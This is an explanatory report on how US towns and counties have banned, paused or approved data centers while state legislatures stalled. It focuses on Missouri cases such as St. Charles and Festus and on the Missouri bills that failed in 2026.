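# Local bans and pauses on data centers where US states have not set limits

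## Who decides whether a data center is built

In June 2026, city councils and county boards across the United States were turning data centers away while bills to regulate the industry stalled in state legislatures. Sewell and Quinn (2026) reported this pattern for the Columbia Missourian in *Where legislatures lag, local officials are stopping data centers altogether*. Missouri lawmakers had passed 100 bills that session and, according to KCUR's *Missouri lawmakers passed nothing on data centers* (2026), none concerned data centers.

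Local governments often decide whether a data center is built, partly because state legislatures have been slow to act, but also because states gave them the power to regulate land long before anyone proposed data centers. A developer therefore usually needs approval from a town or county, whatever the legislature has done.

### What developers want to build

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers, along with the cooling equipment and backup generators that keep them running. The largest kind, hyperscale data centers, run cloud computing and artificial intelligence (AI). The Missouri Department of Natural Resources uses the term for facilities of 10,000 square feet or more, some with over 5,000 servers, which often need more than 30 megawatts (MW) of power and from 10 to more than 100 acres of land. According to *Data Centers*, a Kansas Legislative Research Department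 memo for state lawmakers, hyperscale data centers usually have at least 5,000 servers, and the biggest buildings exceed a million square feet.

Some current projects are far larger than these thresholds. The largest projects under way in Missouri cover 400 to 900 acres, according to Wiseman (2026), writing for the Center for Energy Law and Policy at Penn State. Hyperion, the campus Meta is building in Louisiana, will cover about 3,650 acres. Its design allows for up to 5 gigawatts (GW), or 5,000 MW, about a fifth of what all of Louisiana's power plants can generate in summer.

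The Kansas memo cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a typical AI-focused hyperscale center consumes as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. Water use is harder to estimate because it depends on the cooling system. Evaporative cooling uses less electricity than ordinary air conditioning but consumes much more water. The agency puts the average for a 100 MW center in the United States at roughly 530,000 gallons a day, of which the site itself consumes about 190,000.

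AI has multiplied data center proposals because training a model and answering users' queries both take large amounts of computing. Wiseman cites the Pew Research Center's count of more than 3,000 operating data centers in the United States and, as of April 2026, more than 1,500 in development. Other counts are higher because some include closet-sized server rooms. Pew found that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas but 67% of planned ones are in rural areas, so the decision now often falls to county boards that have never faced such a decision.

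### Which government controls what

According to Wiseman, local governments control whether and where a company may build a data center, but they don't make most of the other decisions that shape its effects.

| Government or body | Main powers over a data center |
|---|---|
| City, town, township or county | Zoning, annexation, building permits, noise and light rules, local tax deals, and water service where the utility is local |
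| State | Electric utilities and their rates, air and water permits, most siting of power plants and transmission lines, sales-tax exemptions, and the extent of local power |
| Regional grid operator | Planning for transmission and generating capacity, and connections to the grid |
| Federal government | Pollution standards, endangered species, oversight of the transmission grid, and permits for some energy projects |

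Zoning divides land into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. The local government responsible for zoning varies by state. The National Association of Counties' *The County Landscape Project* (2026) finds that counties in 37 states hold or share authority over private land outside any city, an area equal to about 41% of all land in the country. Townships do most of the zoning outside cities in the Northeast and share it with counties in much of the Midwest. Cities zone the land inside their own limits, including any neighboring parcels they annex. In Texas, cities can zone but counties generally cannot, so whether a data center can be built may depend on whether its site is inside a city.

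State agencies get involved later than local officials and review less of a project. The Missouri department has no definition of a data center and does not regulate data centers as such. It learns of a project when the developer applies for a permit, usually after local officials know. A developer needs a permit from the department to disturb an acre or more of land, discharge into a river, or use generators that could emit more than a set amount. But the department does not limit how much water anyone uses within the state, and it leaves noise, light and zoning to local officials. A Missouri town worried about running short of water therefore cannot count on a state permit to protect its supply.

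The state also decides how much power its localities have. Under home rule, a local government may act on local matters unless state law forbids it. Under Dillon's Rule, it may do only what the state has expressly authorized. The doctrine a state follows does not by itself determine how much control localities have over land use. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule but gives its counties extensive control over development, and Wiseman notes that localities in many Dillon's Rule states have detailed land-use ordinances. Local control depends on the statute that grants zoning power and on any later statute that takes some of it back.

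Taking power back in this way is called preemption, and it is common. NACo, which lobbies for counties and dislikes the trend, counted 27 states that passed laws in 2025 overriding some part of local land-use authority, often to get housing or energy projects built. It also found that such bills were slightly more likely to pass in home-rule states, so home rule offers little protection. The clearest case for data centers is West Virginia, which has barred local governments from controlling the construction and location of data centers it certifies as "high impact".

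The federal government has a smaller role. Federal agencies set standards for air and water pollution, many of which states administer, and Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* lists federal permits that some types of power generation require. These requirements do not amount to a general federal permit for a data center. President Trump has issued executive orders to speed construction, but *Federal AI Data Center Policy Meets Resistance from State Lawmakers* (Scarboro and Miller, 2026) points out that they do not override state authority over land use, zoning or utilities. Congress could probably go further. A Congressional Research Service report of September 2026, which Legis1 summarized, identifies the power to regulate interstate commerce as a basis for federal rules on siting and construction, though no court has ruled on whether that power covers data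 centers.

### From land option to building permit

A developer typically pays landowners for an option, the right to buy their land at an agreed price within a set period, and then approaches local officials. It may ask those officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement before it names the company that will use the site. In *Memo to New Governors and Legislators on Effective Data Center Reform*, LeRoy (2026), a longtime critic of development subsidies, describes the usual methods of secrecy as nondisclosure agreements, code names for projects, and proxies who buy the land. LeRoy argues that the secrecy exists to keep residents from organizing. Developers and some mayors answer that no company can negotiate for land while its competitors watch.

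Officials can decline to sign, as the commissioners of Monroe County, Georgia, did when they voted down a request from Google, partly out of concern about the state's open-records law, according to 41NBC's *As data centers eye Monroe County, officials look to other communities*. A refusal does not stop a project, but it may involve the public sooner. LeRoy wants states to require full disclosure 90 days before any final vote on a large project, with at least three public hearings in between.

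If a data center fits the existing zoning rules for its parcel, the project is a by-right development, and no elected body has to approve it. In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, the first phase of one such project needed only administrative approval from a few city officials. There was no vote or hearing, and Route Fifty's *Data center growth drives locals to fight for more say* (2025) quotes a resident who was furious to learn of the approval after the fact. Older zoning codes make such surprises more likely because many never mention data centers. The City of St. Louis found that its code treated them as an "office" or a "warehouse", categories that earlier officials had written for much quieter uses.

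Local officials who want a say over by-right projects have to change the code, preferably before an application arrives, because state law often protects a developer who holds a valid permit and has started to build. Many first adopt a moratorium, a time-limited halt on accepting or approving applications, usually while staff write new rules. A ban has no end date and prohibits data centers, or those above a stated size, throughout a jurisdiction or in certain zones. A moratorium can lead to a ban. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* presents Groton as a model. The institute campaigns for limits on the industry, as does Local Progress, a network of local officials. Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026) advises members to skip the moratorium wherever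 they have the votes and the legal authority for a ban.

A moratorium may also end with data centers allowed under stricter rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* describes a common result in which an ordinance reclassifies data centers as an industrial use, requires a special permit, and sets minimum distances from neighbors and limits on noise and water.

If the zoning code does not allow a data center on the parcel, the developer must ask for a rezoning, a change in the uses the law permits there. Planning staff review the application, a planning commission usually holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the city council or county board votes. Local governments have the most control at this vote, because members can weigh the whole project, including whether they want this kind of industry at all. If they vote no, the developer cannot lawfully build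 the data center there under the existing zoning.

Some codes include a middle option, the conditional use permit, which allows a use case by case when zoning does not allow it automatically. The local body can attach conditions, such as a noise limit or a particular cooling system, but it has less freedom to refuse because it generally has to apply criteria already written into the ordinance. Trey Wilson, a land-use lawyer in San Antonio, told the San Marcos Daily Record that a city or county cannot reject a project merely because it is controversial, and that a developer could sue one that did.

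Much still depends on the county board members who vote. Two Illinois counties about an hour apart made different decisions under the same state law. In April 2026, the Sangamon County Board approved a $500 million data center after several contentious meetings. Bottar reported in *As people protest data centers across the Heartland, lawmakers rush to regulate* that the Champaign County Board unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium that same month.

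Around the time of the vote, the developer may also negotiate a tax agreement, often an abatement that reduces or waives local property tax for a number of years. LeRoy cites an $8 billion abatement for a single Amazon campus in Indiana. Officials can refuse such a deal, which removes an incentive to build but not the permission. Jessica Fitzwater, the executive of Frederick County, Maryland, thinks counties lose nothing by refusing. "They will pay whatever you assess them," Fitzwater told other county officials at a meeting that NACo covered. Frederick County instead controls the industry through zoning, which leaves roughly 1% of the county's land open to data centers.

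The project then needs contracts for power and water. State regulators oversee the terms on which most private electric companies serve very large users, known as large-load customers, and a council has no vote on those terms unless the city owns the electric utility. But local bodies often supply the water. In April 2026 the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority, near Detroit, halted new water and sewer service to data centers for a year. According to Resilience, this blocked a project of the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory from getting the water it needed. Such a halt works only against projects that depend on the local system, so it has less effect on a developer with its own wells or with cooling that needs little water.

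The building permit comes last. Staff check the plans against building codes and any conditions the council imposed, and issue the permit if the plans comply. Opponents who first hear of a project at this stage have usually missed the vote that could have stopped it.

### What a local vote cannot reach

Electricity rates are the clearest example. A utility spreads many of its costs over all the customers in its territory, so a town that refuses a data center may still help pay for the power lines that serve one 50 miles away. States can require large users to cover the cost of the equipment built for them, and twelve states have special rate schedules for large loads, according to the Kansas memo. Other customers' rates may still rise. Wiseman reports that Virginia's legislative audit commission found that rising demand can push up rates by itself, and that it estimated the average household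 served by Dominion Energy could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, before inflation.

A county board also cannot control what neighboring counties do. During the debate on Champaign County's moratorium, board member Stephanie Fortado warned that neighboring counties were not doing the same work and that a developer could build right on the border, where the project would still affect Champaign's water and utility rates. Kate Stoll of the American Association for the Advancement of Science told Bottar of a county whose commissioners tried to slow down a proposal, only for the developer to sign a deal in a neighboring county. "They got the externalities without the benefits," Stoll said, meaning that the first county shared the side effects but none of the revenue. Stoll did not name the county. The AI Now Institute cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state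 line into Mississippi.

Such moves weaken the case for leaving the decision to localities, as people on both sides of the data center debate have said. A county that refuses alone may give up the tax revenue and still bear part of the harm. Jonathan Coppess, who directs an agricultural policy program at the University of Illinois, said "this isn't fair to put on a county board". But he doubted that states could easily manage it either, because water and electricity cross state borders too.

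### Who gains and who pays

Most states still offer tax incentives to attract data centers, even as local boards argue over individual sites. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which tracks state law, counted 38 such states as of June 2026. The Kansas memo reports that total, but its footnote names only 36 states. One of the missing states is Massachusetts, which adopted an incentive in 2025, according to *Data Centers* (McWard, 2026), a presentation by an NCSL analyst. *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 2026) counts 40 states, using a broader definition that includes special utility rates and other breaks.

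The most common incentive exempts the owner from sales tax on servers and other equipment. It is valuable because the equipment is expensive and owners replace servers every three to five years. The state treasury bears most of the cost, which exceeds $1 billion a year in Texas and in Virginia. Local governments can lose money too, even though they didn't vote on the exemption. AI Now Institute's *Key Considerations for Policymaking on Data Centers* explains that in many states the exemption waives the local share of the sales tax along with the state's. Texas leaves the local share in place.

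The largest public gain, property tax, goes mainly to the host locality and its schools. In Loudoun County, Virginia, the standard example, data centers have added billions of dollars to the tax base. Central Pines Regional Council (2026) notes that Virginia taxes the equipment as well as the buildings. A county that grants a generous abatement, or is in a state that does not tax the equipment, should expect less revenue. Jobs are a weaker argument in either case. McWard reports up to 1,500 jobs during construction and about 10 to 20 permanent ones.

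The host community thus stands to collect most of the new revenue, but it also lives with the noise and the strain on local water. People who had no vote on the project face higher electricity bills. On money alone, one would expect host towns to be the industry's most dependable supporters. Mike Cierpiot, a Missouri state senator reluctant to regulate large power users further, could not see why they were not, arguing in Sewell and Quinn's *'They're already here'* (2026) that most of the tax money goes to local governments and school districts and little to the state.

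## Missouri towns turn projects away, 2024 to 2026

Some Missouri towns have refused tax revenue from data centers, and others have voted out officials who agreed to take it. In June 2026, Sewell and Quinn reported in the Columbia Missourian on Peculiar, St. Charles, Festus and Independence. Peculiar and St. Charles each stopped a data center. Festus approved one, and the project continued even after voters removed every council member on the ballot.

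Reporters picked these towns because something dramatic happened there, so the cases cannot show how often Missouri councils reject data centers. They are more useful for seeing what influenced officials once a fight had begun. The reporter for Iowa Public Radio's *Data center backlash unites some Missouri and Kansas towns* searched news coverage for communities that had halted data centers, a method likely to miss councils that approved one without a fight. Sewell and Quinn cite tallies of at least 91 active data centers in the state and at least 14 in development. Some very large projects are going ahead, and Benmamoun (2026), in *Missouri wants AI data centers. Communities want answers*, mentions Google's planned $15 billion data center in New Florence and a $1.4 billion one in Liberty. New Florence has about 700 residents, according to the Iowa Public Radio story.

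### Peculiar

In October 2024 the six aldermen of Peculiar, a town of about 3,000 people near Kansas City, voted unanimously against a 500-acre data center campus that Diode Ventures wanted to build. Residents had organized on Facebook and put up yard signs under the slogan "Don't Dump Data on Peculiar". They worried about water rates, traffic, noise, light and the loss of small-town life. Iowa Public Radio counts Peculiar among the first documented US towns where residents organized and defeated a data center.

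Accounts differ on how the town blocked the project. Iowa Public Radio says the town refused to rezone the land. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics, which Iowa Public Radio lists among its references, reported at the time that officials had removed data centers from the town's ordinance, blocking a $1.5 billion project. Removing data centers from the ordinance would have a broader effect, because any later developer would have to persuade the town to change the code first. A council that only refuses one rezoning may face another application the next year.

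The vote gave opponents what they wanted but did not restore calm. Sewell and Quinn report that the acrimony led Mayor Doug Stark and City Administrator Mickey Ary to resign. Zach Poland, then an alderman, decided not to run again. He called the opposition "publicly vile" and "vicious", and said it left him exhausted and convinced that public service was not for him. The University of Michigan's Ford School, in a case study far more sympathetic to the residents, also warns that such negotiations can leave citizens and officials trusting each other less, even when residents get a say.

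Poland advises other officials to declare their neutrality early. If he had to do it again, he said, he would tell people, "Just hold on, nothing is done". The advice makes most sense if residents believed the town had already decided, a suspicion that came up again in St. Charles and Festus.

### St. Charles

In 2025 the developer CRG, an arm of the construction company Clayco, proposed a 440-acre, $1 billion data center in St. Charles, a suburb of St. Louis. Mayor Dan Borgmeyer told Sewell and Quinn that he would "love to have the $9 million a year" in revenue and that the city's casino brings in about as much.

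Residents worried about their water supply, which was already contaminated, and expected higher electricity rates. They fought the project on Facebook, and public meetings turned into shouting matches. Refusing the project could protect their water more than their rates, which might still rise if the data center were built elsewhere in the utility's territory.

In August 2025 the city council unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium on new data center applications, one of the first by any American city. CRG withdrew its plans the same month, according to Leader Publications' report *Council OKs data center agreement*. On May 19, 2026, with the moratorium still in force, the council approved a second measure. Sewell and Quinn describe it as an effectively permanent ban on data centers. Benmamoun describes it as an effective ban on large-scale ones, which suggests that smaller facilities may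 still be possible. St. Charles County later adopted a six-month pause, so a developer could not avoid the city's ban by moving to county land.

Secrecy was a major reason people opposed the project. City staff had signed nondisclosure agreements, and the public did not know which company would use the data center. Tim Kline, a local farmer, asked how officials could work for the people of St. Charles if they could not discuss the project before voting on it. St. Louis Public Radio later obtained documents that linked the project to Google.

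Borgmeyer thought residents were misinformed and had overreacted to the nondisclosure agreements. He argued that competition for these projects is intense and that no city can do business while its rivals know all its plans. "So, the NDA became the villain," he said. Jacob Montgomery, a political scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Iowa Public Radio that the companies' case for confidentiality had some merit, but that confidentiality came "at a real cost in terms of public trust".

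Council member Justin Faust complained that the developer supplied little information and that its representatives could not answer basic questions. He gave this as a reason for the moratorium and said that developers who want support need to address residents' concerns before those concerns spread. A nondisclosure agreement may explain why nobody would name the tenant, but it is a weaker excuse for failing to answer basic questions, since a developer could answer those better without giving anything away to a competitor.

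### CRG tries Festus

CRG next proposed a data center in Festus, which E&E News' *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal* describes as a city of 12,000 people on the Mississippi River, half an hour south of St. Louis. The 361-acre site was slightly smaller than the one in St. Charles, but the estimated cost was higher, at $6 billion. CRG would develop the property for another company to operate. It had not named that company by June 2026, so it is unclear whether this was the St. Charles project in a new place or a different one.

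City emails that residents obtained under the Sunshine Law, Missouri's open-meetings and open-records law, show that officials were talking to CRG by August 2025, the month it left St. Charles. Leader Publications, summarizing reporting by TV station KSDK, said that CRG had offered input on the city's data center rules and that city leaders had arranged closed-door meetings between CRG and council members. Governor Mike Kehoe had also taken an interest before a pivotal council vote.

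Council members met the developer in groups too small to form a quorum, which kept the meetings private. Greg Camp, then the city administrator, acknowledged that this was the purpose and said the practice was not unique to this project. He described the talks as "hypotheticals". Steve Jeffery, a lawyer for the opponents, called the small meetings a way to "skirt" the Sunshine Law.

The Festus council then passed three measures unanimously in 28 days, according to a timeline in Leader Publications' *No plans yet submitted for proposed Festus data center project*. On October 27, 2025, it approved its first data center regulations, covering matters such as noise, lighting, parking and notice to owners within 1,000 feet. On November 10 it annexed about 240 acres that CRG had expressed interest in. Two weeks later it rezoned about 370 acres from residential and non-urban use to industrial.

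More than 100 people came to the rezoning meeting, most of them opposed. Leader Publications' *Festus council approves rezoning request for data center project* reports that many watched from the lobby or from outside the front doors. Erica Carter, who became a leader of the opposition, later told Government Technology that the proposal "hit Festus so quickly that nobody knew what a data center was". The rezoning was probably the council's best chance to refuse the project, and it passed before most of the opposition had organized.

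In February 2026, opponents gave the Festus city council a petition with 1,400 signatures asking for a public vote on a ten-year ban. City officials replied that Festus had never adopted procedures for initiatives or referendums, and the city's lawyer said the question could not go on the ballot. Half the council's seats were up for election in April.

Mayor Sam Richards chose to negotiate. In a statement the City of Festus (2026) posted on February 25, he said he wanted an agreement that would secure long-term benefits for the city and set expectations for the developer on residents' concerns.

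### The March vote and the April election

The council took up the agreement on March 30, 2026, in a high school gymnasium. Thirty-nine people had registered to speak, and 27 did so before the two hours allowed for public comment ran out. All 27 opposed the project. A beekeeper warned about pollinators, and another speaker had counted 19 uses of "weasel words" in the 29-page agreement. Others objected to the secrecy and to the refusal to hold a public vote. At a meeting the day before, leaders of the opposition group Wake Up JeffCo had spoken of higher electric and water rates, noise, health problems and lower property values.

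City attorney Brian Malone described what CRG would pay:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| City utility tax | $8 million a year at first, rising to $22 million a year in 2031 |
| Community benefit payments to the city | $3 million a year for five years, then $5 million a year for five more |
| New firehouse | Up to $5 million |
| Property tax and payments in lieu of it, city's share | $89 million over 25 years |
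| Property tax and payments in lieu of it, all taxing districts | $800 million over 25 years |

Malone put the total at $1.3 billion over the life of the agreement. Utility tax alone would eventually bring Festus more than twice what Borgmeyer had hoped to get in St. Charles. The agreement came with an estimate of 150 jobs, down from the 200 permanent jobs CRG had forecast in November. Even 150 would be high by local standards. Meta's data center in Kansas City supports just over 100 permanent jobs, and the one in Liberty is expected to create at least 30.

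Malone also told the crowd that rejecting the agreement would not necessarily stop the data center. He said CRG could still build under the city's ordinances, but without the voluntary buyout program or the environmental restrictions the city had negotiated. The crowd had nearly drowned him out by the time he finished.

The council approved the agreement 6–2, with Staci Templeton and Brian Wehner voting no. KRPS's *Festus council approves $6 billion data center plan despite massive public pushback* (2026) reports that many in the audience called their votes a "surprise move". Templeton said the next day that she was optimistic about the benefits but had reservations. Council members and CRG's representatives left through the back doors while angry residents faced a line of police. Richards still did not believe that the crowd spoke for the city, saying, "That is not how most people feel in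 Festus."

Eight days later, on April 7, all four incumbents on the ballot lost. None received more than 35% of the vote, according to Audacy's *Festus Voters Oust Councilmen Amidst Data Center Fight*. Carter said turnout had more than doubled for a municipal election. "[The incumbents] made their bed, and they had to lay in it," she told KCUR, in *Missouri residents opposed a data center. Their effort became national news* (2026). The result may also reflect anger at how the council had handled the data center, but it is hard to reconcile with the mayor's view that opponents were a vocal minority.

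Three of the four defeated members supported the data center, though Sewell and Quinn describe all four as supporters. The fourth, Wehner, belonged to the council that unanimously approved the annexation and rezoning in November, but he later voted against the agreement.

Templeton resigned on April 13, the day the new members took office. Both members who had voted against the agreement were now gone. The council had four newcomers who had campaigned against the project, three members who had voted for the agreement, and one empty seat. If the newcomers voted together, they had a majority of one.

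### What the new council could undo

The new members could not easily reverse most of what the old council had done. The land was inside the city and already zoned industrial, and CRG had its agreement. If they canceled only the agreement, they might lose the restrictions and payments and still get the data center, as Malone had warned in March.

However, CRG had not submitted plans, requested permits or begun to build when the council met on June 8. The new members may have had some room to change the zoning or adopt a moratorium, though the signed agreement made either riskier. Leader Publications' *Festus hires special counsel* reports that the council voted 7–0 on May 26, after a long discussion, to hire a law firm as special counsel.

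The day after the election, Wake Up JeffCo and four nearby property owners sued the city and CRG. They allege that the old council broke the open-meetings law and, according to Leader Publications, want the court to invalidate the council's actions on the project. Their filing includes text messages in which city officials discussed the plan months before the public heard of it. Grawitch (2026) quotes an exchange in which one person wrote that drivers passing at highway speed would have little time to read a sign and might mistake it for a construction sign.

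Opponents also tried to remove the mayor and the three remaining members who had voted for the agreement. The county clerk certified their recall petitions by June 1, but a week later the council refused to call the elections. Leader Publications' *Festus City Council derails recalls* reports that three of the four newcomers voted for the recalls, while the fourth, Allen McCarthy, sided with the three targeted members. The motions to recall the mayor and two of those members failed 4–3. The third member, Mike Cook, abstained on his own recall, and Mayor Richards broke the resulting 3–3 tie by voting no.

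The crowd shouted McCarthy down when he tried to speak, and he declined to explain his votes afterward. He may have been following legal advice. Malone had told the council that state law requires a recall petition to set out facts amounting to misconduct in office, meaning an unlawful act or a failure to perform a legal duty. He said the petitions complained of poor transparency but did not allege that anyone had acted unlawfully. Carter replied that the council had to put the recalls on the ballot once the clerk had certified the signatures.

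A resident asked a court to order the Festus council to call the recall elections (Stetina, *Resident asks court to compel Festus council to call recall election*). A judge dismissed the case on August 31 (Carbery, *Festus council recall suit dismissed*).

CRG meanwhile proposed a smaller project, showing the council a revised design in a closed session on June 29. CRG (2026) said the plan was "meaningfully smaller" than the city's ordinance allows, with larger setbacks, landscaped berms and closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water. It credited residents' feedback for some of these changes. The opposition may therefore have won a better project, although a developer's conceptual plan is not binding until it becomes part of an approved plan or a contract.

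The new council then helped the project proceed. On August 24, a majority approved further annexations connected with it (Carbery, 2026, *Festus approves more data center-related annexations*). On September 28, the council authorized an agreement with the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell to begin work on improving the city's water system for the data center (Carbery, *City Council OKs engineering work tied to data center development*).

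The newcomers' late arrival does not easily explain these decisions. The rezoning came before they took office, but the council approved the annexations and the engineering contract afterward. The four newcomers had a majority only when they all agreed, and the recall votes had already shown that they sometimes did not. Richards could break a tie. In August he said he had no plans to put a moratorium on the agenda "at this time" (Carbery, *Festus mayor has no plans to place data center project moratorium*). Templeton's seat was still empty in October (Carbery, 2026, *Festus City Council seat remains open six months later*).

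CRG's president, Chris McKee, said on October 15 that preliminary work was tentatively on target to begin in November (Carbery, 2026, *Data center work tentatively on tap; CRG president gives Festus project update*). The residents' lawsuit remained the main threat to the project. A hearing on summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial, was scheduled for December 10 (Carbery, *Data center summary judgment hearing set*).

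Marty Joe Murray, a Democratic state representative from St. Louis, told Sewell and Quinn that residents whose representatives do not listen should turn to elections rather than state rules on local government. Festus voters had done so, by a wide margin, eight days after the council approved the agreement. By October, the project's design was smaller and a lawsuit was pending, but the council had not voted to stop or pause the project.

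### Independence and St. Louis

Voters in Independence, a suburb of Kansas City, also punished officials for supporting a data center, removing two council members who had approved tax breaks for a data center company. Separately, three residents sued to force a public vote on the ordinance approving a Dutch AI company's plan, according to Palmer in *Independence judge promises ruling by end of week in residents' lawsuit*. The complaint in Independence was partly about the tax breaks, which a council can refuse while still allowing the data center.

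In St. Louis, by contrast, Mayor Cara Spencer wanted the city to be "open for business, but business on our terms". In September 2025 she issued an executive order that restricted where data centers could locate while city departments drafted permanent rules, and required applicants to be more open. The planning agency published a report and proposed zoning rules in February 2026, and the planning commission then held the first of a series of public meetings on them. The city says feedback from residents and the industry shaped the later draft. On August 28 the Board of Aldermen advanced a framework that covers location, energy use, noise and light.

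St. Louis, which already had 12 data centers, has also set conditions on individual projects. Its Board of Public Service unanimously approved a conditional use permit for a data center at the old Famous-Barr warehouse, with requirements on noise, walkability, sustainability, and the use of power and water. The city also announced that it had negotiated terms for a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises local benefits.

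Differences in process may help explain why Festus and St. Louis fared differently. The choice of conditions over a ban does not, because Festus had also allowed a data center under local rules and a negotiated agreement. Festus moved from a planning commission recommendation to adopted regulations in 11 days, after private talks with the developer. St. Louis spent most of a year on its framework and debated the proposals in public. Opponents there have still sued to stop a proposed $3 billion data center near the Armory, a city landmark.

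### Why officials changed position

Borgmeyer gave the plainest explanation, telling Sewell and Quinn, "The public does not want it, and so therefore I'm supporting their wishes." He still wanted the revenue and thought many of the objections were mistaken. His account suggests that opponents can change an official's position without winning the argument about water or electricity, if they make their opposition clear enough. Faust, by contrast, had his own reason to pause, because he could not get answers.

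Six of the eight Festus council members still voted for the agreement after months of protest, and three of the six lost their seats a week later. The council had annexed and rezoned the land before most residents knew what a data center was, so refusing in March would have meant admitting that those votes were a mistake. In Peculiar and St. Charles, the opposition organized before the developer had secured what it needed, so officials could refuse without reversing a series of their own votes.

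Montgomery thinks officials' early enthusiasm was understandable. Attracting investment from a growing industry is "what we normally really want from elected officials", he said, and the reaction caught many of them off guard. Peculiar's experience suggests that officials face pressures beyond the fear of losing office. Its leaders sided with the opponents, but several still left public life because of how people had treated them.

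None of these officials said they acted because the state had failed to. The dates also suggest other motives, since Peculiar refused its data center in 2024 and St. Charles adopted its pause in August 2025, well before Missouri's bills died in May 2026. In some cases the towns influenced the legislature. Murray said public meetings in St. Louis had inspired his bill, and Representative Colin Wellenkamp, who sponsored another, represents part of St. Charles. State inaction may still have made local officials' work harder, since they had to judge water and power use without state standards written for data centers.

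Wellenkamp expects moratoriums to continue until developers become more open with local governments. In August 2026 the House Future Caucus, the bipartisan group he chairs, published a guide to help cities and counties evaluate proposed data centers. It calls for developers to disclose their ownership, their affiliates and the main parties to a project. Residents of St. Charles had been unable to get this kind of information a year earlier. The guide is not law, so each city or county decides whether to insist on these disclosures.

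## Why state bills failed in early 2026

Missouri's 2026 legislative session ended on May 15 without a vote on any bill to regulate data centers. "Legislation traditionally lags very far behind technology," Representative Mike Costlow, a Republican who sponsored one of the bills, told Sewell and Quinn. Many people explain the local refusals similarly, saying that town councils have to act first because legislators are too slow to write rules for a fast-growing industry.

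Some state bills failed in early 2026 because legislators meant to act but ran out of time. Others failed because someone with power over the bill decided against it. Missouri's House speaker thought towns should decide for themselves, and Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium that the legislature had passed.

### What Missouri's bills would have done

Representative Colin Wellenkamp and Costlow introduced two identical bills, House Bills 3362 and 3364, in February 2026. According to Leader Publications, Costlow told a House committee that the measure was "a pro-consumer protection bill" and was neither for nor against data centers.

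The bill's rules on electricity rates would have covered city-owned utilities and customer-owned cooperatives. According to the Missouri House of Representatives' official summary, *HB 3362*, these utilities would have had to set separate rates for any customer likely to need 50 MW or more, so that other customers would not bear unreasonable costs. Water suppliers would have faced a similar rule for customers likely to use more than 2 million gallons a day, or more than 80% of a system's available capacity.

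Electric companies would also have needed a load-shedding plan for each large-load customer, saying whose power to cut first in an emergency. Elyse Schaeffer of the Missouri Coalition for the Environment described this to KCUR as a kill switch for data centers. Missouri's *House Bill No. 3362* is milder than that and requires only that the plans give priority to keeping power on for homes and critical facilities. For utilities with 250,000 customers or fewer, the bill also defines a large-load customer as one that needs between 50 and 100 MW. This leaves out customers that need more than 100 MW and seems to be a drafting error.

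The bill's water permit would have been a bigger change, because Missouri has no such limit. Anyone withdrawing more than 2 million gallons a day, averaged over a month, would have needed a five-year permit from the Department of Natural Resources. Farms and public water systems would have been exempt. The department could have granted a permit only if the withdrawal took no more than 80% of the source's capacity and did not interfere with other uses. It would have published each permit holder's water use every year and could have revoked permits in a drought.

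Many data centers would probably have stayed below that threshold. Data centers consume an average of 190,000 gallons a day on site for every 100 MW of capacity, according to the International Energy Agency, so one would need about 1 GW to consume 2 million gallons a day. However, some cooling systems use far more water than the average, and a site may withdraw more than it consumes.

In two other House bills, Marty Joe Murray, the St. Louis Democrat, proposed rules on cooling and public reporting, and Scott Cupps, a Republican from Shell Knob, proposed requiring state approval for each site.

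| Bill | Data centers covered | Main requirements | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 3362 and HB 3364 (Wellenkamp, Costlow) | Any large user of power or water, not only data centers | Separate rates, load-shedding plans, state water permits | Committee hearing on March 30, no vote |
| HB 2239 (Murray) | AI data centers of 100 MW or more that open or expand after August 28, 2027 | Closed-loop or equally efficient cooling, annual environmental and health reports, fines of up to $50,000 a day | Reached a committee on the last day of the session |
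| HB 3390 (Cupps) | 25 MW or more | Approval by a state siting board, limits on location, no public incentives | No hearing |

Cupps's bill, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 3390*, was the strictest. It would have kept data centers at least ten miles from agricultural, recreational and conservation areas and five miles from state waters. Few places in Missouri could meet those conditions, so the bill came close to a ban. Local governments would still have held hearings, but a board of statewide elected officials would have made the final decision on each project.

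### How the Missouri bills stopped

HB 3362 got the only hearing on hyperscale data centers that session. Twelve witnesses supported it in person, and more were still waiting when the meeting ended. More than 70 people sent supportive testimony online. Wellenkamp recalled one piece of testimony against the bill and told KCUR that every committee member supported it when he polled them afterward. The session had 46 days left, but the House never voted on the bill.

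When reporters asked why the House had not moved forward, House Speaker Jon Patterson called data centers a local issue and said that "people back home are fully capable of getting together and deciding for themselves". The Missouri Municipal League, which represents cities, took a similar position. Its director, Laura Holloway, said a data center might be a great fit for some communities and not for others.

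Late filing may have hurt HB 3362, but it cannot explain what happened to Murray's bill, which he filed on December 8, 2025, a month before the session began. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *HB 2239*, lists two formal readings in January and then nothing until May 15, when the House referred the bill to a committee. Murray thought the subject had attracted less attention when filing opened and expected it to be a higher priority in 2027.

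Any bill that passed the House would probably have gone to the Senate committee of Mike Cierpiot, the Republican who had sponsored the state's major energy law the year before and was reluctant to regulate large power users further. Wellenkamp said the Senate would have to "come around". The House bills all died before reaching Cierpiot's committee, so his objections were not the cause, but they were a likely obstacle for later.

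House members did not get another chance in 2026. Representative Tricia Byrnes asked for a special session but learned there would not be one. Patterson agreed to her request for a House hearing in September, but a rally on September 16 replaced it, according to *Data center protesters fill Missouri Capitol seeking a statewide construction moratorium* (Kellogg, 2026).

### The law Missouri already had

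Governor Mike Kehoe argues that Missouri already protects its residents. In *Data Centers in Missouri*, his office promotes data centers as a source of growth and points to Senate Bill 4, the energy law that Cierpiot sponsored and Kehoe signed in 2025. The office says the law prevents companies from passing the costs of new data centers on to communities.

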